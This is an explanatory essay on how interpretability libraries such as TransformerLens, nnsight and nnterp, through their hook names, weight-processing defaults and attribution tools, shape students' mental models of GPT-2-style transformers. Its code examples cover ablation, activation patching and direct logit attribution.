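# How TransformerLens, nnsight and Similar Libraries Shape Students' Mental Models of Transformers

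## Transformers, interpretability libraries and mental models

TransformerLens and nnsight are software libraries for looking inside trained language models. A student can use them to run a model on some text and inspect the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and predicting the next word. The libraries differ in what they call those numbers, whether they rewrite the model's weights first, and whether they run the original model or a rebuilt copy. Most of these conventions exist for good reasons, but they also affect what the student believes about transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models.

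### The forward pass

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The forward pass is the calculation that turns the input tokens into those probabilities. The usual teaching example is GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes the small version of GPT-2, which represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and has 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer with 12 heads, followed by an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network).

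Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$. The model looks up one row of an embedding matrix $W_E$ for the token and one row of a second matrix $W_{pos}$ for the position, and adds them:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

Each block $l = 1, \dots, L$ then computes an attention output $a^l$ and an MLP output $m^l$, and adds both to the vector it started from. LN stands for LayerNorm, a normalization step with its own learned constants at each place where it occurs:

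$$a^{l} = \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1^{l}(x^{l-1})\big)$$

$$m^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2^{l}(x^{l-1} + a^{l})\big)$$

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes a block in just this form. After the last block comes one more normalization, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token:

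$$\ell_i = \mathrm{LN}_f(x_i^{L})\, W_U \qquad\quad p_i(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_i(v)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_i(u)}}$$

$\ell_i(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, a score that can be any real number. The formula on the right is the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels. A logit therefore means little by itself, but the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

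That leaves the insides of the two layers. For an attention layer with normalized input $u$,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(u)_i = b_O + \sum_h \Big( \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(u_j W_V^h + b_V^h) \Big) W_O^h$$

Head $h$ computes a value vector at each position, averages the values at the current and earlier positions with weights $A^h_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by its output matrix. The weights are positive and sum to 1. They come from a softmax over scores $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$, where the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are two further linear functions of $u$ and $d_{head}$ is their length. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately, with a nonlinear function $\phi$ between two matrices:

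$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = \phi(u W_{in} + b_{in})\, W_{out} + b_{out}$$

Each layer adds to the vector $x$ rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, meaning it normalizes each layer's input. Post-norm models, such as the original 2017 transformer, normalize after each layer. Pre-norm models do not normalize the stream itself, so the vector's length grows with depth, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out.

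### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot w + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the gain $w$ and bias $b$ are learned. (Real code also adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the division did the useful work and that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm keeps only the division:

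$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot w, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

On their tasks it performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Most current models use it.

A small example shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ. For $x = (1, 1, 3, 3)$, with gain 1 and no bias, LayerNorm gives $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ and RMSNorm gives roughly $(0.45, 0.45, 1.34, 1.34)$. Adding 10 to every coordinate leaves the LayerNorm result unchanged, but RMSNorm then gives about $(0.91, 0.91, 1.08, 1.08)$. Doubling $x$ changes neither result. If the mean of $x$ is already zero, the two formulas agree apart from the bias. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) builds on this agreement by suitably centering the weights that feed a LayerNorm, so that RMSNorm can replace it without changing any prediction.

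### Why ordinary model code is awkward to study

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out, from its weights and behavior, which algorithms it has learned. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and made progress by rewriting the equations in equivalent but unusual forms. They argued that this should help because the form of a computation that people find easiest to understand is probably not the one that runs fastest.

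Most published model code is written for speed. HuggingFace's Transformers library, from which most people load open models, stores the weights as attributes of the model, so one line of Python fetches any of them. Activations are harder to access. The vector $a^5$ exists only while the model is processing a prompt; a function computes it, adds it to something else and discards it. PyTorch, the underlying framework, lets a user attach a function, known as a hook, that runs whenever a module of the network finishes. But a hook reaches only the module's inputs and outputs, and the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ are typically a local variable inside the module. Names also vary between models. As Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp*, the list of blocks is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other.

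Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework paper, ran into this after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", and released TransformerLens in 2022, originally as EasyTransformer. It puts a named hook point on every activation its developers thought notable, and a single call returns the model's output and all of those activations. Until a redesign in April 2026, it did this by copying each model's weights into its own transformer implementation. It now wraps the original model.

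nnsight takes the model as it comes. The user opens a block of code and writes ordinary Python about any internal value, such as "set the output of this layer to zero" or "save that one", and nnsight carries out the instructions at the right moments of the real forward pass. It works with any PyTorch model, and the same code can run on a remote service, NDIF, when the model is too large for the user's own machine.

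nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight, written by Clément Dumas. It gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names while leaving HuggingFace's code to do the computing. Whenever it loads a model it runs tests, for instance that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention really affects the output.

### How a library shapes a mental model

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, a student might use one to predict that switching off a certain attention head will make a certain word less likely. A mental model is good to the extent that its predictions come true, including predictions about transformers the student has not yet examined.

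The names given to intermediate values influence which questions students ask. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the GPT forward pass as pseudocode in which a single variable, $X$, starts as the embeddings, has each layer's output added to it, and is finally overwritten by its own normalized version. Someone could implement this correctly without ever thinking of $a^5$ as a separate object. TransformerLens stores each $a^l$ and $m^l$ by name in a dictionary, so the obvious next step is to ask how much layer 5 contributed to an answer.

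Silent changes are more likely to mislead students. Before version 3, TransformerLens by default rewrote a model's weights while loading them. One of the changes made the coordinates of every residual stream vector in GPT-2 average to zero. A student who measured that average would find zero at every layer and position, and could reasonably conclude that GPT-2 had learned to keep it there. The same measurement on HuggingFace's version would give a nonzero average. The documentation describes the rewriting, but students would have to suspect something before they looked it up. Version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old treatment, which removes this problem but creates a smaller one for people who learned on the older versions. TransformerLens's migration guide says that "the mental model is the same" for loading a model, but the activations may differ from the ones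 they used to get.

It also matters whether the library runs the original model or a reimplementation, which can differ slightly. In some architectures, slight differences grow. Mixtral, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, and a rounding error can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests at half precision, the error in the logits relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is too small to mislead a beginner. Checking for larger discrepancies is not easy, however, because TransformerLens uses one implementation for many GPT-style models, and its *Getting Started* says the resulting code "can be difficult to read".

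Teachers rely on the same conventions. The Bau Lab, David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, tells readers of a teaching page that they can "lightly ignore the layer norm when building intuition", because its learned constants fold into the next layer. This is right for the gain and the bias, but the division by $\sigma$ remains. Doubling the final residual stream vector leaves every logit unchanged because $\sigma$ doubles too, whereas a student who forgets the division will expect every logit to double. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports fine-tuning every GPT-2 model to work without LayerNorm, which raised cross-entropy loss by only 0.03 for the largest. However, the GPT-2 that students download has not been altered this way and still divides by $\sigma$.

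### Three kinds of convention

How far a convention can mislead depends on what it preserves. Folding, which multiplies a LayerNorm's gain and bias into the next layer's weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Centering the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which changes the logits but not the probabilities. Some rewritings preserve the output only for certain architectures. Removing the mean from everything that layers add to the residual stream is harmless in GPT-2, where each LayerNorm would subtract it anyway, but would change the predictions of a model with RMSNorm.

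Names can depend on the architecture too. The reference page for TransformerLens' older loading class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists `W_pos` among a model's matrices, with a warning that it works only for models with absolute positional embeddings. Many newer models encode position inside the attention scores and have no such matrix, so $x^0$ is just the token embedding.

Students can test how most conventions affect a model's outputs by running the same prompt through GPT-2 with and without the convention, then comparing the logits and log probabilities. Both agree up to rounding with folding, but only the log probabilities agree with a centered unembedding. Agreement on GPT-2 doesn't guarantee agreement on Llama, which uses RMSNorm, so students need to repeat the comparison for each new model family when a convention depends on the architecture.

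The documentation sometimes blurs the difference. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the logits will not match HuggingFace's after weight processing because "folding changes weights". Folding does change the weights, but the same page calls it mathematically equivalent. In GPT-2, the mismatch comes from centering the unembedding, which happens in the same call.

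## Hook points: naming the places where a model can be read or changed

PyTorch can show a user only what enters or leaves a module, so TransformerLens inserts extra modules wherever a student might want to look. Each one is a HookPoint, an identity module that returns exactly the tensor it receives and has a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores`. The source code of GPT-2's attention layer, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), contains the line `attn_scores = self.hook_attn_scores(attn_scores)`. This line normally does nothing, but if a student has attached a function to the hook point, PyTorch calls that function with the tensor. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the function can return a tensor of the same shape to replace the original, or return nothing to leave it unchanged.

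Lloyd gives an example of the problem this solves. ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP, and no module outputs that product. In Llama and GPT-2 an experimenter can still read it because it is the input of another module, but that depends on how the programmers chose to write the code. Changing such a value is harder than reading it because the experimenter has to change it separately for everything that uses it.

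### Reading and changing GPT-2

`run_with_cache` reads everything at once:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
prompt = "The cat sat on the"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
```

The logits have shape (1, 6, 50257), for one prompt, six positions and 50,257 vocabulary tokens. The prompt has five tokens, but TransformerLens adds a start-of-text token at the front by default. It does this even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other position is relevant. A student who forgets the extra token will read or edit the wrong position.

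The cache is a dictionary that maps names to tensors. For example, `cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]` has shape (1, 6, 768) and holds the residual stream after block 5. Blocks are numbered from 0, so this is the sixth block and the vectors are $x^6$.

`run_with_hooks` changes things. Here is an ablation, which removes one attention head to see what the model does without it:

```python
def remove_head(z, hook):
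    z[:, :, 7, :] = 0
    return z

ablated = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)]
)
change = ablated.log_softmax(-1)[0, -1] - logits.log_softmax(-1)[0, -1]
```

The function receives `z`, each head's averaged value vectors, with shape (1, 6, 12, 64). The axes are prompt, position, head, and the 64 numbers for each head. The second argument, `hook`, is the HookPoint, which lets one function behave differently at different places. The line `z[:, :, 7, :] = 0` sets head 7 (the eighth head) to zero at every position, and `return z` passes the edited tensor back to the model. The pair inside `fwd_hooks` attaches the function to a hook point for this run only. The last line compares log probabilities at the final position, so a value of $-0.7$ for " mat" would mean removing the head roughly halved that word's probability.

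In terms of the attention formula, the edit subtracts one term from the layer's output:

$$a^6_{\text{ablated}} = a^6 - z^{7}\, W_O^{7}$$

The MLP in block 5 and everything in blocks 6 to 11 then run on the altered stream. The measured change therefore includes how later layers respond to the missing head and can differ a lot from what the head itself adds to the logits.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, and what it removes depends on how the library stores the weights. GPT-2's value vectors include a bias $b_V$. Attention weights sum to 1, so the whole bias ends up in `z`, and the code above deletes it. In TransformerLens' compatibility mode, weight processing moves this bias into the layer's output bias $b_O$, where editing `z` doesn't affect it. Moving the bias doesn't change the model's predictions, but it changes the result of the ablation. Someone who runs an old tutorial's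 ablation on version 3 without compatibility mode may get different numbers for this reason alone.

In the beginners' tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, StefanHex rarely uses ablation because it can "mess up your model". The tutorial instead uses activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different prompt. GPT-2 completes "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart". StefanHex ran the same text with the surname Carroll, saved the residual stream, and used one line in a hook function to copy the vector at the surname's position after block 6 into the original run. GPT-2 then preferred "Carroll", so the vector still carried the surname at that depth.

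Students can easily leave a hook attached by mistake. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* warns that hooks are global state, so if a student attaches a corrected version of a faulty function without removing the original, the faulty one still runs. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks at the end by default, but `add_hook` doesn't.

Another mistake is to misspell a hook name. In TransformerLens' source code as of June 2026, `run_with_hooks` looks up each name and skips any it doesn't find, without raising an error. A student who tries to change head 7 but types `blocks.5.atn.hook_z` instead of `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` gets the ordinary logits back and may conclude that the head has no effect. If the change is exactly zero at every token, that is a good reason to check the spelling.

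### The names inside one block

These are the main hook points in block 5, in the order the model computes them. All names begin with `blocks.5.`, and $u$ is the normalized vector that enters the MLP. The shapes are for the six-position prompt and follow the list of activation types in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*.

| Older name | Name in version 3 | Contents | Shape |
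| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` | $x^5$ | (1, 6, 768) |
| `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | `attn.q.hook_out`, etc. | queries, keys, values | (1, 6, 12, 64) |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | same | $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}$ | (1, 12, 6, 6) |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | same | attention weights $A_{ij}$ | (1, 12, 6, 6) |
| `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | (1, 6, 12, 64) |
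| `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` | $a^6$ | (1, 6, 768) |
| `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in` | $x^5 + a^6$ | (1, 6, 768) |
| `mlp.hook_pre` | `mlp.in.hook_out` | $uW_{in} + b_{in}$ | (1, 6, 3072) |
| `mlp.hook_post` | `mlp.out.hook_in` | $\phi(uW_{in} + b_{in})$ | (1, 6, 3072) |
| `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` | $m^6$ | (1, 6, 768) |
| `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` | $x^6$ | (1, 6, 768) |

I'd expect most students to learn more from checking this list than from reading it.

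StefanHex's tutorial has readers compute an attention score by hand from one query and one key, then a `z` vector from the pattern and the values, and compare both with the cache. Readers can just as easily check that `hook_resid_pre` plus `hook_attn_out` equals `hook_resid_mid`, up to rounding.

Only the attention scores and the attention pattern have two position axes, because attention is the only step that combines positions. The query axis comes before the key axis. StefanHex recommends the words "query" and "key" over "source" and "destination", because people mix up the direction. A later token attends to an earlier one, but the information moves from the earlier token to the later one.

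A student can also use the order to work out what an edit can affect. Overwriting the queries changes the scores, the pattern and everything after them, while overwriting the pattern leaves the queries and scores as they were. A student can therefore overwrite the pattern to make a head attend to a particular token and see whether the prediction changes.

One vector can have several names. For example, $x^6$ is the output of block 5, the input of block 6, and the input of block 6's first LayerNorm. Across both naming schemes it has five names, which all return the same values when read but are not interchangeable when editing. Replacing the tensor at `blocks.6.hook_in` changes the residual stream, whereas replacing it at `blocks.6.ln1.hook_in` changes only what the attention layer reads. Since `hook_resid_mid` is now another name for the input of a LayerNorm, anyone who patches there should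 check that the edit also appears in `hook_resid_post`.

### What the list leaves out

StefanHex describes the cache as containing "almost all internal activations you ever care about" and points readers to its keys for a list of everything they can patch. This is good advice for a beginner, but the keys cover only the places the library's developers chose to name. Neither $A_{ij} v_j$, the part of `z` that comes from one earlier token, nor the vector that a single MLP neuron adds to the residual stream has a key. A student can calculate both from cached tensors and weights, but must first think to do so.

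Some hook points are off by default. `attn.hook_result` holds what each head separately writes to the residual stream, with shape (1, 6, 12, 768), and works only after the user sets `use_attn_result` to true. Storing it takes 12 times as much memory as `hook_attn_out`. For a 1,024-token prompt at 32-bit precision, that is about 450 MB over GPT-2's 12 layers instead of 38 MB. A similar setting, `use_split_qkv_input`, gives every head its own copies of the inputs to its queries, keys and values. Without it, a student can overwrite one head's query but can't change the input to that query alone. The defaults are sensible, but they make the attention layer look like the smallest unit that writes to the stream, even though its output is a sum over heads.

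The word "input" is ambiguous in a pre-norm model, because a layer's input could be the residual stream or the normalized version of it. In GPT-2, `mlp.hook_in` holds the normalized vector, because the block applies LayerNorm before it calls the MLP. The older `hook_mlp_in` is supposed to hold the stream before LayerNorm, but TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, from May 2026, treats the two as names for the same tensor. By June, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* had dropped that alias from the block. The source code now describes `hook_mlp_in` in compatibility mode as coming before normalization, once the user has switched it on.

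Students can find out which side of the LayerNorm a hook is on by doubling the tensor at that hook. Doubling it before LayerNorm has practically no effect on the MLP's output, while doubling it after LayerNorm doubles the input to $W_{in}$. The side also matters in any experiment that adds a vector to a layer's input, because a vector of the same size has a different effect before LayerNorm than after it.

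### Blocks without a middle

`hook_resid_mid` assumes that attention finishes before the MLP starts. In some models both read the same vector. Penzai's *build_gpt_neox_block* gives the formula for GPT-NeoX, which in the notation used for GPT-2 is

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1^{l}(x^{l-1})\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2^{l}(x^{l-1})\big)$$

GPT-J, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon also use parallel blocks. A student could compute $x^{l-1} + a^l$ in these models, but no layer takes the sum as input, so TransformerLens omits the hook point.

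In GPT-2, an attention head can fetch a word and the MLP in the same block can use it. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP that can use the word is in the next block. Twelve GPT-2 blocks therefore allow a chain of 24 layers, each using the output of the one before, while 12 parallel blocks allow a chain of only 12. A student who learned on GPT-2 and assumes that attention always runs before the MLP will propose mechanisms that Pythia cannot implement.

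TransformerLens could give more warning that Pythia's blocks have no `hook_resid_mid`. Reading it from the cache fails, which at least alerts the student, but patching it with `run_with_hooks` does nothing, just as patching a misspelled name does. Using `ln2.hook_in` instead doesn't help, because the second LayerNorm in a Pythia block reads the block's input, $x^{l-1}$. Students would benefit from the advice in TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents that work on the library, to test whether `resid_mid` exists "rather than assume".

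### Old names and new names

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a move to the names in the table's second column. In the new scheme, every component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, and the rest of the name gives the component's place in the model. The older names still work as aliases, but Larson, the library's main maintainer, lists them as candidates for removal in version 4.

The older names describe roles. A beginner can see from `hook_resid_pre`, `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_resid_post` that these are three readings of one residual stream, and an experiment written for GPT-2 can use the same names on Llama. Existing tutorials and notebooks also use them. But the names only work if the model has the roles they describe, which earlier versions guaranteed by using a single implementation. Larson calls that design beautiful in theory, but fitting each new architecture into it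 took a lot of work.

The new names describe locations, so anyone who knows a model's components can guess most of them. They also imply less about what a tensor is for, which suits unfamiliar architectures better. In models with several residual streams, for example, `hook_in` holds the whole stack, while `hook_resid_pre` holds only the active stream.

The new TransformerLens names obscure a distinction that beginners need. `blocks.5.hook_out` is the residual stream, whereas `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` is the attention layer's addition to it. The older names, `hook_resid_post` and `hook_attn_out`, made the difference obvious. nnterp's `layers_output[5]` and `attentions_output[5]` have much the same problem as the new names.

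*TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of TransformerLens' own documentation, lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once correctly as the attention layer's output and once incorrectly as the "residual stream after attention", with `hook_resid_mid` as its older name. The code maps `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`. GPT-2's attention layer calls `hook_out` on its own result before the block adds that result to the stream, so `attn.hook_out` is $a^6$. A student who believed the incorrect entry and set `attn.hook_out` to zero would expect to erase everything the model had computed by that point, but would remove only one layer's contribution.

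The same page lists `attn.hook_result` as an older name for the attention layer's total output, which has no head axis, but the older hook kept the heads separate. Checking shapes catches this error but not the confusion over `attn.hook_out`, because $a^6$ and $x^5 + a^6$ both have shape (1, 6, 768). Subtracting `hook_in` from `ln2.hook_in` and comparing the result with `attn.hook_out` catches that confusion.

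The documentation is also inconsistent about when the older names become available. The compatibility mode page says they register only after the user turns that mode on, while TransformerLens' migration guide says they work on any model loaded in version 3. The code matches the migration guide. It registers the older names as aliases when it loads the model, and adds them to the dictionary of hook points without checking for compatibility mode. Compatibility mode also folds and centers the weights by default, so a student who turns it on just to use `hook_resid_pre` will be studying different activations from those in HuggingFace's GPT-2. Passing `no_processing=True` keeps the original weights.

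## The residual stream as a sum of contributions

The hook points give every layer's output a name of its own, and in GPT-2 those outputs add up to something useful. Each block only adds to the vector it receives, so the final residual stream at any position is

$$x^{L} = W_E[t] + W_{pos} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a^{l} + m^{l}\big)$$

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream after the last layer is the sum of 26 vectors: a token embedding, a position embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this sum and describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect each other by writing vectors into the stream and reading them out, so layer 9 can read what layer 2 wrote even if the layers in between don't use it. Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what they call virtual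 weights, which show how much of the first layer's output the later layer reads.

The formula for this sum depends on the architecture. In a post-norm model, the final vector isn't a plain sum of layer outputs because each normalization rescales the contributions of all earlier layers. Models with several residual streams need a different formula.

### Direct logit attribution

Suppose GPT-2 has to choose between " Mary" and " John" as the next word. Let $\delta$ be the unembedding column for " Mary" minus the column for " John". The gap between the two logits is then

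$$G = \mathrm{LN}_f(x^L)\cdot\delta = \frac{\big((x^L - \mu)\odot w\big)\cdot\delta}{\sigma} + b\cdot\delta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x^L$, and $w$ and $b$ are the final LayerNorm's gain and bias. Now replace $x^L$ with the sum of its components. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the dot product is linear, so each component $c$ gets a term

$$A(c) = \frac{\big((c - \bar{c})\odot w\big)\cdot\delta}{\sigma}$$

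with $\bar c$ the mean of its coordinates. These terms add up to $G$, apart from the constant $b\cdot\delta$. Direct logit attribution is the practice of computing them and reading each as that component's contribution. With RMSNorm the derivation is the same, except that $\bar c$ and $b$ disappear.

The term for the token embedding is the easiest to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next word from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which words tend to follow which. The same path from embedding to unembedding exists in every larger model, where it still seems to help with predictions such as "Obama" after "Barack".

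### The calculation in TransformerLens

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2", fold_ln=True)
prompt = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

parts, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
terms = cache.logit_attrs(parts, " Mary", " John")[:, 0, -1]
```

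`decompose_resid` stacks the 26 vectors into a tensor of shape (26, 1, 15, 768). `logit_attrs` first passes them to `apply_ln_to_stack`, which subtracts each vector's mean and divides all 26 by the same $\sigma$, cached during the forward pass. If each component were divided by its own $\sigma$, the components would no longer sum to the normalized residual stream. `logit_attrs` then takes each vector's dot product with $\delta$, and the last line keeps only the final position.

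The terms don't quite add up to the real gap because `logit_attrs` leaves out the final LayerNorm's bias. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* reports a gap of 3.34 for this prompt and mentions that the bias favors " John" over " Mary" by about 1, so the 26 terms should sum to about 4.3. The demo runs each sentence twice, once with each name as the right answer, so that the bias cancels in the average.

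A bigger discrepancy appears if the student loads the original weights. In TransformerLens' source code as of June 2026, `apply_ln_to_stack` never multiplies by the gain $w$, because folding should already have moved $w$ into the unembedding. This is why the code above sets `fold_ln=True`. The student can catch both problems by comparing the sum of the terms with the actual gap.

The library's documentation warns that keeping track of indexes is the main source of bugs here, and its own example contains an indexing bug. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache* runs an eight-layer model trained on children's stories on "Why did the chicken cross the" and computes attributions to " road" for ten components at seven positions. It then calls `torch.argmax` on the whole (10, 1, 7) tensor to find the most important component, and prints `3_attn_out`, the sixth label. But `argmax` flattens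 the tensor first, so an index of 5 means component 0 at position 5, which is the token embedding of " cross". The example therefore attributes to an attention layer what is probably a simple association between "cross" and "road". The position is also wrong, because the model predicts " road" from the final " the". Selecting the last position before calling `argmax`, as the code above does, avoids both errors.

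The student must also choose how finely to divide the sum. `get_full_resid_decomposition` splits attention layers into heads and MLPs into neurons, which gives 144 heads and 36,864 neurons for GPT-2 small. A layer whose total is near zero may contain one head that pushes the output strongly toward " Mary" and another that pushes it strongly toward " John".

### What the attribution predicts

Students naturally read an attribution of 2 as "without this component, the gap would be 2 smaller". A made-up model with one attention layer, one MLP and no bias shows when this holds. Its embedding, attention and MLP contribute 1, 4 and −2 to the gap before normalization, and the final standard deviation is 2.

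| Situation | Embedding | Attention | MLP | $\sigma$ | Gap | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original run | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | – |
| Attention removed, nothing else changes | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| $\sigma$ changes too | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1.25 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| $\sigma$ and the MLP both change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The top row is exact. The contributions sum to 3, dividing by 2 gives 1.5, and the attributions of 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0 also sum to 1.5. The second row shows what attribution predicts when attention is removed, a drop of 2.0. But in a real model, removing a vector from the stream changes the stream's standard deviation. If $\sigma$ falls to 1.25, the gap becomes −0.8 and the real drop is 2.3. The MLP also takes attention's output as input, so its own output may change as well. In the last row, the MLP had only been counteracting attention, so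 its contribution falls to zero when attention is removed, and the drop shrinks to 0.7.

The decomposition of the original run is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing a component assumes that $\sigma$ stays fixed and that the outputs of later layers don't change. The second assumption is easy to forget because every $a^l$ and $m^l$ is a function of the terms before it, yet writing them as a sum makes them look independent.

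Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive how much the normalization matters when no later layer responds. If removing a component with attribution $A$ changes the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, then

$$\text{change in } G = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,G - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,A$$

In the example this is $0.6 \times 1.5 - 1.6 \times 2.0 = -2.3$. Subtracting the predicted change, $-A$, leaves an error of $(\sigma/\sigma' - 1)(G - A)$, so a smaller $\sigma$ enlarges the gap that remains after the removal. In the example that gap favored the wrong word, so the shift added to the damage. Usually the remaining components still favor the right word, and the shift hides part of the damage.

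The formula also works for a single logit, but small changes in $\sigma$ then have large effects. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has an attribution of 0.5, and $\sigma$ falls by 2%, the logit drops by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. This is a good reason to attribute gaps rather than single logits. In one of the demo's prompts, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and leads " John" by 2.74, so a 2% rescaling moves the logit by 0.36 but the gap by only 0.05.

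*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the size of this error. It compares each attention head's attribution with the exact effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. This is the difference between the second and third rows of the table. On average, the attributions were off by 49% of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In models retrained to work without LayerNorm, the attributions matched the exact effects. *IG-Lens* (2026) integrates through the normalization instead of freezing it, so that the layers' shares add up to the total change in a token's probability.

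### Components that work through others

Attribution doesn't count a component's contribution if it only affects the answer through later components. In the " Mary" and " John" task, GPT-2 has to identify the names in the sentence, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other. The heads that detect the duplicate write information that later heads use. They can be essential to the answer while writing almost nothing in the direction of $\delta$. A student who looks only at the attributions will then see the last step of the mechanism and miss the others.

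Measuring direct contributions tilts the results toward late layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which attributes predictions to single neurons, credits the later half of its model with about twice as much direct contribution as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components had nearly the same effect in both halves, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

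### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that at most layers and on most prompts, removing a layer's output lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's attribution to that answer. One would expect the opposite, because removal also deprives later layers of their input. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. To remove a layer's output, they replaced it with the layer's output on other prompts.

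To find out why, they recomputed every later layer's attribution after each replacement. In their examples, knocking out one attention layer made a slightly later one contribute more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs had been lowering the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it, much as in the last row of the table. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches models to cope with missing parts, but this model was trained without dropout.

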